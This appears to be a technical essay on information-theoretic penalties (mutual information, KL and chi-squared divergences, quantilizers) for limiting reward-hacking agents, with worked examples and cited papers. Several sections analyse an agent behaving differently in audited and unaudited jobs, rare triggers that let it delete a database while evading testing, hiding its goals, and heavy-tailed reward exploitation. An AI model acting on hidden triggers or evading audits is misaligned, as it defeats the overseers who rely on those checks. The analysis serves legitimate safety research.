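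That reply seems right to me about where the safety comes from, although itaibn0's argument is a fair warning against quantilizing over random programs. A limit on mutual information is also much weaker than a limit on output bits, because an agent with zero mutual information can still delete the database every time, while an optimizer with no bits of output can't choose anything. Mutual information counts only what the action reveals about the state, so selecting one action out of a million and then repeating it forever adds none. In coding terms, optimizing the reference fits the code to the agent's habits, so the agent's most frequent action gets the shortest message.

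### Weighting the two parts separately

Since the penalty is a sum, designers could give each part its own weight and maximize

$$\sum_s p(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)-\lambda_I\,I(S;A)-\lambda_b\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,b).$$

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) describes an objective with two such weights for fitting statistical models, and credits the idea to Esmaeili and colleagues (2019). For an agent with $\lambda_I>0$, setting the derivative with respect to the policy to zero gives

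$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ m(a)^{1-w}\,b(a)^{w}\,e^{r(s,a)/\lambda_I},\qquad w=\frac{\lambda_b}{\lambda_I}.$$

With equal weights, $m$ drops out and the solution is the usual one for a fixed base. With $\lambda_b=0$, $b$ drops out and the reference is the agent's own average. In between, the reference blends $b$ with that average. Distral has this form, with a uniform distribution as $b$ and the weight on the random-behaviour bonus as $\lambda_b$.

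In the server example, the best policy ignores the state, so its mutual information is zero and $\lambda_I$ makes no difference. The probability of deletion depends only on $\lambda_b$, the weight on the slack. It is 7 in a million at $\lambda_b=1$, 55 in a million at 0.5, 2.2% at 0.2 and 99.8% at 0.1. Designers who wanted to reduce the penalty for departing from the base would have to know roughly how much extra reward a harmful action could earn.

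A small weight on the slack can still keep rare actions in use. In the earlier example, the assistant receives ambiguous instructions one time in ten and, at $\lambda=0.5$ with an optimized reference, never asks about them. If $\lambda_I$ stays at 0.5 and the slack toward a uniform base gets a weight $\lambda_b$ of only 0.05, the assistant asks about 24% of ambiguous instructions and 0.6% of clear ones. With any positive $\lambda_b$, every action that the base includes keeps some probability, because giving a missing action a tiny probability reduces the slack penalty by more than it can lower the reward or raise the information penalty.

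Designers could also penalize only the slack. This would keep the agent's overall action frequencies near the base's but let it move actions freely from one state to another. The clerk answers 20% of questions, whether routine or hard. A desk that answered 40% of the hard questions and none of the routine ones would have the same overall frequencies and therefore no slack. But it would answer twice as many hard questions as the clerk, and three quarters of those answers would be wrong. This policy has a penalty of 0.16 nats against the clerk as a fixed base, all of it mutual information.

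## What does an information cost protect?

An agent that optimizes its own reference policy can delete the database in every state without incurring any information cost. Even without a trusted reference policy, the cost still limits how much the agent's behavior varies between situations and how far it can exploit random errors in its proxy reward.

### Behaving alike when watched and unwatched

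Suppose a company audits half of the server agent's jobs, and the agent can tell which ones. The audits are good evidence about the other jobs only if the agent behaves similarly in audited and unaudited jobs. A standard measure of the difference is the *total variation distance* $d$, the largest gap between the probabilities of any set of actions under two policies. If $d=0.2$, any kind of harmful action is at most 20 percentage points more common in unaudited jobs than in audited ones.

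Mutual information limits $d$ through Pinsker's inequality, which holds for any two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\ \ge\ 2\,d(p,q)^2.$$

Because the two contexts are equally likely, the marginal policy lies exactly halfway between the watched policy and the unwatched one, at a distance of $d/2$ from each. The KL divergence from each policy to the marginal policy is therefore at least $2(d/2)^2=d^2/2$. The average of these two divergences is the mutual information $I$, so

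$$d\ \le\ \sqrt{2I}.$$

With a budget of 0.02 nats, $d$ can't exceed 0.2. An agent that backs up the data in 60% of watched jobs and 40% of unwatched ones has a difference of 0.2 and an information cost of 0.0201 nats, which is very close to this limit. The true limit is tighter for actions that the agent never takes in one of the contexts. If it never deletes a database when watched, a budget of 0.02 nats would let it delete one in at most 5.7% of unwatched jobs.

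Real jobs differ in many other ways, but the bound still holds if $I$ is the mutual information with the whole state, because an action can't reveal more about one feature of the state than about all of it. But a useful agent needs a lot of information. The help desk uses 0.37 nats to answer 90% of routine questions and 10% of hard ones. With the same budget, it could follow company policy 90% of the time when watched and 10% of the time when unwatched.

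Designers could instead give the reference all the information except whether the job is watched. The penalty would then apply only to the agent's use of that one fact, and the desk could tell routine questions from hard ones without being penalized. But designers would have to know every clue the agent might use to recognize an audit, and withhold them all from the reference.

### Rare triggers

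Now suppose that the special context has a probability of $w$ instead of one half. The marginal policy then lies at a distance of $(1-w)d$ from the policy in the special context and $wd$ from the ordinary policy, and the same argument gives

$$I\ \ge\ 2w(1-w)\,d^2.$$

When $w$ is small, the right-hand side is also small, even if the two policies have no actions in common. The exact information cost of a complete switch is $-w\ln w-(1-w)\ln(1-w)$, the entropy of the context.

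| Probability of the context | Information cost of a complete switch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.693 nats |
| 1 in 10 | 0.325 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 0.056 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0079 nats |
| 1 in a million | 0.000015 nats |

An agent with a budget of 0.02 nats could therefore behave completely differently in any context rarer than about one in 340. For example, it might work properly for years and then delete everything when a particular customer's name appears.

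A fixed penalty weight gives somewhat more protection than a budget, because extra reward from a rare context is also rare. If the context occurs once in 1,000 jobs, a complete switch is worthwhile only if it yields at least $7.9\lambda$ more reward each time. For a one-in-a-million context, the threshold is $14.8\lambda$. Making a trigger a thousand times rarer, and much harder for testers to find, therefore less than doubles the extra reward required each time.

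The bound also doesn't depend on what the agent does. An agent that deletes the database in every job has $d=0$, as does one that never deletes anything. The company benefits because a common bad habit should show up in the audits.

### Hiding a goal

Limiting how much behaviour depends on the context also limits how much an observer can learn about the context. With two equally likely contexts, an observer who sees one action can guess the context correctly with probability at most $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the action distributions in the two contexts. If the action and context share 0.02 nats of information, this is at most 60%. That is reassuring when the context is whether someone is watching, because the agent acts much the same either way. It is less reassuring when the context is the agent's goal, because the action then reveals little about that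 goal.

In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used such a penalty to hide an agent's goal on purpose. At the start of each episode, the agent learned which of two goals would earn a reward. They penalized the mutual information between goal and action in each state, so the reference was the agent's own policy averaged over the two goals. In other runs, they reversed the sign and rewarded the agent for revealing its goal.

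The first test was a five-by-five grid with goals in the top left and top right corners. With the penalty, the agent moved straight up for as long as it could while still reaching its goal in the fewest possible steps. With the reward, it headed left or right from its first move. Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent to infer the goal by watching the first. This observer took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first agent hid it than when it shared it. They trained ten observers for each agent and reported the best one, so the result doesn't come from a poor observer.

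In that grid, the agent could hide its goal without losing reward, because many routes were equally short. In a second game, hiding the goal for longer meant giving up some reward. The agent needed a key to open the right door, and it could either take the key for that door or make a detour to a master key that opened both. Agents without the penalty never made the detour, and the observer reached the door first or tied nearly every time. With the penalty, the agent learned to go for the master key in about half of the training runs, and the observer then reached the door first or tied much less than half the time.

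If the information cost were zero, no observer could guess the goal from the agent's actions better than chance. Strouse and colleagues also point out that Distral, a multitask method that keeps each task's policy close to a shared one, corresponds to the goal-hiding version of their penalty. They leave open whether training agents to transfer skills between tasks also makes their goals harder to infer. They suggest that people would more easily understand and predict an agent that shares its intentions. An overseer might therefore want the agent's actions to reveal its goal but not to depend on whether anyone is watching, which would mean rewarding information about the goal and penalizing information about whether the agent is being watched.

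### Robustness to changed conditions

An agent that uses little information about its surroundings should be less sensitive to changes in them. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine tested this with simulated robots in *Robust Predictable Control* (2021). Their agent compresses each observation into a short code, and a learned model predicts the next code from the previous code and action. The penalty is the log-ratio between the actual distribution of codes and the predicted one, so the agent is penalized only for information it couldn't predict.

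They prove a bound that also has the form of Pinsker's inequality. If the agent uses at most $C$ nats per episode, running it without any new observations loses at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible total reward. For $C=0.02$, this is 10% of the maximum. Their robots typically used far more information. At 0.3 bits (0.21 nats) per observation, the bound exceeds $R_{\max}$ after about ten observations, so the evidence for robustness has to come from the experiments.

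Eysenbach and colleagues tested compressed policies by dropping observations at random, letting an adversary disturb the robot or its observations, making the robot heavier, and making its body more slippery. The compressed policies coped better with each change. Small adversarial disturbances flipped over a four-legged robot that used three bits or more per observation, but not one that used fewer. However, the compressed policies often earned less reward during training, and Eysenbach and colleagues claim only "a modicum of robustness" against adversaries.

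In a driving simulation, compressed policies overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car in front. The penalty produced this apparent caution by rewarding the agent for avoiding situations it would have to watch closely. An agent with more options might also make the road predictable by forcing other drivers off it.

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a penalty whose reference is a running average of the agent's own actions. The agent moved through a series of 20 related grid worlds, spending 100 episodes in each. In one family of worlds, the positions of holes in the ice changed from world to world, and the other family had a cliff and three monsters whose positions changed. They tried 51 penalty weights with 50 random seeds each. With heavier penalties, performance dropped less after each change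 but also ended lower. The drop may have been smaller partly because these agents had less performance to lose.

Wu and Sims also mapped where their agents used information. Under a heavy information penalty, the agents mostly followed their average behaviour but still adapted their actions to their position near holes, the goal and the cliff edge, where the reward function penalized mistakes heavily. Such an agent has no reason to use information to avoid a hazard that its reward function leaves out.

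### The penalty as insurance

In all these experiments the surroundings changed, but the reward still described what the researchers wanted. Some theoretical work treats an information penalty as protection against a wrong reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent with a KL penalty behaves as if an adversary could worsen its rewards within certain limits. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) extends this to agents whose reference is their own average behaviour, and calls the information cost the price of insurance.

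The limits follow from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Let $C(s,a)$ be a hidden cost, which may be negative for some actions. Then for any policy, any reference and any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\ \le\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mathrm{ref})+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{C/\lambda}\big].$$

In the last term, the state comes from its usual distribution and the action from the reference. If that term is zero or negative, the expected hidden cost is at most the agent's penalty. The proxy reward minus the penalty is therefore a lower bound on the agent's true reward.

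For a self-chosen reference, the worst hidden cost that the information cost protects against is $\lambda\ln\big(\pi(a\mid s)/m(a)\big)$. The adversary therefore raises the cost of actions that the agent takes more often in a given state than it does overall. In the help desk example with $\lambda=1$, the agent answers 90% of routine questions, compared with 50% of all questions, so the adversary adds 0.59 to the cost of answering and subtracts 1.61 from the cost of referring. The expected hidden cost is 0.37, which equals the mutual information.

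This insurance does not cover a cost on something the agent does everywhere. If the server agent always deletes the database and each deletion does 10 units of damage, the mutual information is zero and the last term is 10, so the inequality only guarantees that the expected damage is at most 10. For costs outside the covered set, Ortega writes, "the loss could be arbitrarily bad". With the administrators as a fixed base, the last term is only 0.022, because the base's one-in-a-million probability of deletion is small even when multiplied by $e^{10}$.

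### Random errors in the proxy

An information cost protects better when the proxy's errors are random. Suppose a company asks customers to score 100 versions of a reply and uses the version with the highest score. Each score is partly luck, since other customers would have scored the versions slightly differently. The winning version probably had better luck than most, so its score tends to overstate its true value.

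The whole set of scores now plays the part of the state, and the choice of version plays the part of the action. Write $\phi_i$ for the score of version $i$, $\mu_i$ for the average score it would get over many repetitions, and $T$ for the chosen version. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\,\big|\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}.$$

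The theorem assumes that the noise is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[e^{t(\phi_i-\mu_i)}]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $t$, where $\sigma$ measures the size of the noise. This holds for normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and for scores that always lie within a range of width $2\sigma$.

The proof uses the inequality from the insurance argument, with the noise $\phi_T-\mu_T$ as the cost and the company's average choice frequencies as the reference. A choice made from the reference doesn't depend on the scores, so the last term is at most $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$ and the overstatement is at most $\lambda I+\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$. This bound holds for every positive $\lambda$ and is smallest at $\lambda=\sigma/\sqrt{2I}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$.

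If the 100 versions are equally good and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, each version is equally likely to win. The mutual information is $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ nats, the bound is 3.0, and the true average overstatement is about 2.5. If the company instead uses a 0.1-quantilizer with a uniform base, picking at random among the ten highest scores, the mutual information falls to $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ nats, the bound to 2.1, and the true average overstatement to about 1.7. If the company chooses a version before it sees any scores, both the mutual information and the overstatement are zero.

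The bound depends on how much luck affects the choice, not on the number of options. If one of 1,000 versions is so good that it wins 99% of the time, and the others share the remaining 1% equally, the mutual information is only 0.125 nats and the bound is 0.5. In simulations with 1,000 options, Russo and Zou found that the overstatement shrank as the best option's true advantage grew. The relevant information is also about the noise in the reported scores rather than the data in general. For example, when measurements are normally distributed, a researcher can pick the quantity with the highest sample variance and report its average without bias, because the sample average and sample variance are independent.

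An overstated score doesn't always lead to a bad choice. When all 100 versions are equally good, the company loses nothing by using the luckiest one, although it may be disappointed later. The overstatement matters if the company gives something up for a high score, such as by choosing an expensive version. The company can then use the theorem to make a cautious estimate, because the chosen version's expected true value is at least its expected score minus $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$.

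Choosing less greedily reduces the overstatement but can lead to worse choices. Russo and Zou simulated selecting 100 options from 101,000, of which 1,000 had real value. They compared taking the top scores with sampling in proportion to the exponential of the score, the familiar formula with a uniform base. Sampling reduced the overstatement significantly. It was also about as accurate as taking the top scores when the valuable options stood out clearly, but it found fewer of them when their advantage was moderate. A similar problem arises when reinforcement-learning algorithms select actions by noisy value estimates, and Leibfried and Grau-Moya list less overestimation among the known benefits of a penalty toward a uniform reference.

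### From choosing options to learning

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, apply the same reasoning to a learner that picks a model $W$ after seeing a dataset $S$ of $n$ independent examples. Averaging over $n$ examples reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so the average gap between performance on the training data and on new data is at most

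$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(S;W)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a company tunes its help desk policy on 10,000 ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that $\sigma=0.5$. If the tuned policy contains at most 50 nats of information about which customers responded, its average rating among new customers should be within 0.05 of its training average.

This limit applies to the average over many possible datasets, and guarantees about a single dataset are much weaker. Suppose the company wants to be 99% sure that the gap is no more than 0.1. If the policy doesn't depend on the ratings, 265 ratings are enough. If it contains one nat of information about them, Xu and Raginsky's theorem requires about 21,000, because an average of one nat could come from rare datasets that the policy fits very closely.

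A learner can't compute a penalty on $I(S;W)$ from its data, because the reference would be its average output over all the datasets it might have seen, and it has seen only one. Xu and Raginsky therefore replace this average with a fixed distribution $Q$, which gives the usual exponential formula with $Q$ as the base. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average gap is then at most $1/(2\lambda n)$, or 0.005 for 10,000 ratings and $\lambda=0.01$. So even where mutual information is the quantity that matters, a learner may need a fixed reference to control it.

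All of these results assume that very large errors are very rare. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends the theory to heavier-tailed noise, where scores are occasionally wrong by a huge amount. It replaces mutual information with other measures of dependence that give better bounds on the overstatement in such cases.

### Errors that every sample shares

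Russo and Zou define noise as whatever changes when someone collects the data again. In the complaints example, customers rate a false promise highest because they don't yet know that the company will break it. Another group of customers would make the same mistake, so it is part of $\mu_i$, the average score over many repetitions, and the theorem doesn't count it as an error.

Suppose that, in the example of 100 equally good versions with unit noise, every group of customers overrates the same version by 10 points. That version wins practically every time. Since the choice hardly varies with the scores, the mutual information falls from 4.6 nats to almost zero, and so does the bound, while the overstatement rises from 2.5 points to 10. The theorem is still correct, because luck now plays almost no part in the choice. But someone who took low mutual information as a sign of a trustworthy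 choice would trust this choice more than the original one, even though the overstatement is four times as large.

More data doesn't help either, because with more ratings the learner picks the overrated version more reliably. The labelers in Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiment probably shared an error of this kind, if many of them checked for copied sentences instead of checking accuracy directly. Another 60,000 labels from the same people would have reduced the noise in the reward model, but the labels would still have reflected that shortcut.

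### What a fixed base inherits

The penalty toward a fixed base that is the same in every state is at least as large as the mutual information, so limiting the penalty gives both earlier guarantees. If the server agent stays within 0.02 nats of such a base on average, its watched and unwatched policies can't differ by more than 0.2. If a company's choice among scored options stays within $K$ nats of a base fixed before the scores were known, luck can't inflate the chosen option's score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average.

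An average KL penalty toward the base policy is also weak against rare triggers. Suppose the base deletes the database with probability one in a million, and the agent copies the base except in the one job in a thousand that contains a trigger, where it always deletes the database. Its average divergence is only $0.001\times 13.8\approx 0.014$ nats. A quantilizer applies its cap in each state separately, so with $q=0.01$ it would delete the database in at most one in 10,000 jobs with the trigger.

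A fixed base also offers some protection against errors that every sample shares. Let $e(a)$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates action $a$, and let $R$ be the range of these errors. By Pinsker's inequality, if a policy's average divergence from the base is $K$, its average error exceeds the base's by at most $R\sqrt{K/2}$. In the complaints example, the KL-penalized policy is 0.53 nats from the clerk and the hidden cost ranges from 0 to 4, so the average error can increase by at most 2.06. It actually increases by 0.97. With an optimized reference, the same comparison would be between the agent's average error and itself.

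In RLHF, the base depends on the prompt, and the guarantee of similar behaviour no longer follows. Suppose that a base model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time when the prompt looks like a safety test and 50% of the time when it doesn't. A trained model that copies the base has no penalty, but its refusal rates differ by 40 percentage points. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common and the average divergence from the base is $K$, Pinsker's inequality gives

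$$d\ \le\ d_{\text{base}}+\sqrt{2K},$$

where $d_{\text{base}}$ is the difference in the base model's own behaviour. The penalty limits how much inconsistency training can add, but it doesn't remove any that was there before.

The bound on luck still holds, because it only requires a base that doesn't depend on the noise. For any prompt, the divergence from the base, averaged over the ratings labelers might have given, is at least the mutual information between those ratings and the response. Best-of-100 sampling stays within 3.6 nats of the base. If the scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score overstates its quality by 2.5 on average, and the bound is 2.7. The bound requires developers to fix the base model before they collect the ratings. If they first fine-tune it on the same ratings, the base already reflects some of the noise, and the penalty doesn't account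 for that part.

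## When does a fixed base fail to protect?

The guarantees for a fixed base depend on conditions that real systems may not meet. The proxy reward may occasionally be wrong by a huge amount, the agent may act thousands of times in a row, and the base may be only a learned imitation of the people designers trust. Researchers have proposed fixes for most of these problems, but the fixes usually reduce performance somewhat.

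### Errors with heavy tails

Customer ratings can't exceed 5, which limits how much reward a false promise can earn. Many proxy rewards have no such limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies that equal the true reward plus an error. A random quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ax}$ with $a>0$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy's average proxy reward exceeds the target while its KL divergence from the base stays below the limit.

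To construct such a policy, pick a large threshold $t$, copy the base almost all the time, and raise the probability of responses with errors above $t$ to $c/t$. These responses add at least $c$ to the average proxy reward. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(\text{error}>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

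The table compares a heavy-tailed error, which exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, with a light-tailed one, which exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. Every policy in the table gains about 10 points of proxy reward.

| Errors sought | Frequency, heavy tail | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 5% | 0.26 nats | 9.7 nats |
| Above 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.005 nats | 10.0 nats |
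| Above 1 million | 0.0005% | 0.00007 nats | 10.0 nats |

The heavy-tailed policy in the last row is indistinguishable from the base in 99.9995% of cases. If the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's average true reward therefore returns to the base's as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training seems to succeed, but the model is no better than before. It could even be much worse if each of those rare responses did damage in proportion to its error, because the average damage would then grow along with the proxy reward.

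This policy makes the rare responses five million times likelier, which a quantilizer can't do. But a quantilizer can lose its usefulness in a similar way. Kwa and colleagues also consider selecting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the selected responses approach average quality as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small $q$ would then keep its bound on hidden cost but gain almost no true reward.

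The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a fixed penalty weight and an unbounded heavy-tailed reward, there is no best policy, because the normalizing sum $Z(s)$ in the exponential formula is infinite. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both keep growing, and that true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about adjusting the weight to reach a chosen divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They argue informally that once the proxy reward is very large, making the rare errors even larger increases it more than improving ordinary responses does.

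### When the penalty does work

A KL penalty works well when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the proxy is $V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error, the exponential factor splits into $e^{V/\lambda}e^{X/\lambda}$, so the distribution of $V$ shifts exactly as it would under a perfect proxy. For example, if $V$ and $X$ are both normal with a standard deviation of 1 and $\lambda=0.5$, the average true reward rises by 2 points. A perfect proxy would give the same increase, but with a divergence of 2 nats instead of 4.

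Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail if it is weakened slightly. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the rest it has an unbiased error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores go to responses in this middle range with large positive errors. However strictly a developer selects, the chosen responses are on average less than one standard deviation better than the base's average.

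Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha, both open models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Returning the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

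This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Other rewards are more worrying. For example, an agent that trades for profit would have a heavy-tailed reward, because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

Limiting the reward prevents the problem. In the complaints example, counting every rating above 4 as a 4 would cut the KL-penalized desk's false promises from 29% to 13%. But Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping a trading agent's rewards would remove its incentive to avoid huge losses.

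### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

Designers can replace KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, which counts each density ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}-1.$$

For the heavy-tailed policies in the table above, it stays at about 25 in all three rows instead of shrinking to zero. It also limits how far the proxy's error can grow. If $e(a)$ is the amount by which the proxy overrates an action, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

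$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_b[e]\ \le\ \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,b)\ \mathrm{Var}_b(e)}.$$

Designers need to know only the error's variance under the base, not its largest possible value, and they can estimate that variance by checking a sample of the base's actions. In the complaints example, the KL-penalized policy has a chi-squared divergence of 1.64, so the average error can rise by at most 1.12. It rises by 0.97, and Pinsker's inequality gave a limit of 2.06.

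A chi-squared budget gives a bound on rare disasters that lies between those of a quantilizer and a KL budget. A 0.01-quantilizer can have a chi-squared divergence of up to 99, so the table adds a chi-squared budget of 99 to the earlier comparison.

| Probability under the base | 0.01-quantilizer | Chi-squared budget of 99 | KL budget of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 75% |
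| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this into a training method by modifying *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the exponential formula, in which $\lambda$ times the log-ratio equals the reward up to a constant. Huang and colleagues replace the log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to penalizing both divergences. For rewards with a range of $R$, the best policy then makes each response at most $1+R/\lambda$ times as likely as under the base. With $R/\lambda=\ln 100$, this cap is 5.6, compared with 100 for the KL penalty alone.

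They prove that their method comes close to the true reward of any comparison policy that the base covers well. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs and $C$ is the comparison policy's average density ratio. In an example they construct, DPO's shortfall shrinks only as $1/\ln n$, whatever the penalty weight. Increasing the number of pairs from a thousand to a million would halve DPO's shortfall and reduce the new method's by a factor of about 32.

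This theorem assumes that labelers' choices are noisy reports of the true reward, so it doesn't cover errors that most labelers share.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on summarizing Reddit posts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won after one, two and four passes through the data.

| Penalty weight | Passes | With chi-squared penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
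| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The two methods' best results are too close to separate, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. But when the penalty is weak or training runs too long, DPO does badly by comparison. Part of this gap is expected, because the other method applies the same weight to two divergences, which makes its penalty stronger. Still, a method that tolerates a badly chosen weight is valuable to developers who can't measure the true reward.

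### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

An agent that acts many times can reach a state its base would never reach, even if no single action is unusual for the base. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

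Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $\rho>0$ over the states and actions that the base visits. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement over the base, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each reward under the base, and $\mu$ the occupancy measure. They prove that

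$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_b)}\right).$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent improves the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 1.1 standard deviations. At a divergence of 6.25, the guaranteed improvement is zero. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a general guarantee of this kind.

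They tested the idea in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and glucose control, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Task | Base | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
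| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. But for glucose control, the penalty on actions gave no improvement over the base policy, while the penalty on states and actions achieved most of the possible gain. These results somewhat overstate what designers could achieve without knowing the true reward, because it was used to pick the best weight. Occupancy measures are also hard to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the divergence, and the guarantee holds only as far as that estimate is accurate.

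For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty reached a score of 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, from a base of 16.37. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect state-based penalties to matter more as developers train language models to use tools and hold long conversations.

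### Ten choices in a row

The density-ratio cap has the same weakness over a series of choices. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten choices in a row. Each can be up to ten times as likely as under the base, so a particular sequence can be up to $10^{10}$ times as likely. If the administrators would issue ten harmless-looking commands that together destroy a database once in a trillion jobs, the quantilizer might issue them in 1% of jobs.

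Designers could instead have the agent quantilize whole plans. It would draw ten-step plans from the base, rank them by total proxy reward, and pick from the top tenth. No sequence could then be more than ten times as likely as it is under the base, so the probability of the destructive sequence would stay below one in 100 billion.

Quantilizing whole plans would earn the agent less reward, however. Suppose each step's proxy reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and independent of the others. Choosing from the top tenth at every step gains 17.5 points in total, while choosing from the top tenth of whole plans gains 5.5. An agent that quantilized plans could match the 17.5 points with a $q$ of about one in 27 million. That cap is very weak, but still some 370 times tighter than the cap of ten billion for choosing step by step.

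Finding the top plans at such a small $q$ is difficult, since simple sampling would require tens of millions of drafts. Plans also have to include responses to whatever happens along the way. Designers could instead quantilize step by step and keep the overall cap at ten by setting $q$ to 0.79 at each step, but the agent would then gain only 3.6 points.

KL divergence adds up over an agent's steps, as it does over the tokens of a response. If only the average per step is limited, the total can keep growing as the agent works, which allows sequences that are increasingly rare under the base policy.

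### When the base is a learned imitation

Developers rarely have the trusted policy itself, only a model that learned to predict what trusted people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a penalty toward such a model can be much weaker than it looks.

A fixed base can fail to protect partly because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the administrators never delete a database, while a model trained to imitate them deletes one in 1% of jobs. Training minimizes the divergence *from the administrators to the model*, which is only 0.01 nats here. An agent that copies the model gets no penalty, but its divergence from the administrators is infinite.

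In a situation unlike any in its training data, even an ideal imitator should be uncertain about what people would do, so it should spread its probability over many actions, possibly including some that people wouldn't take. The agent can then choose whichever of these actions earns the most reward.

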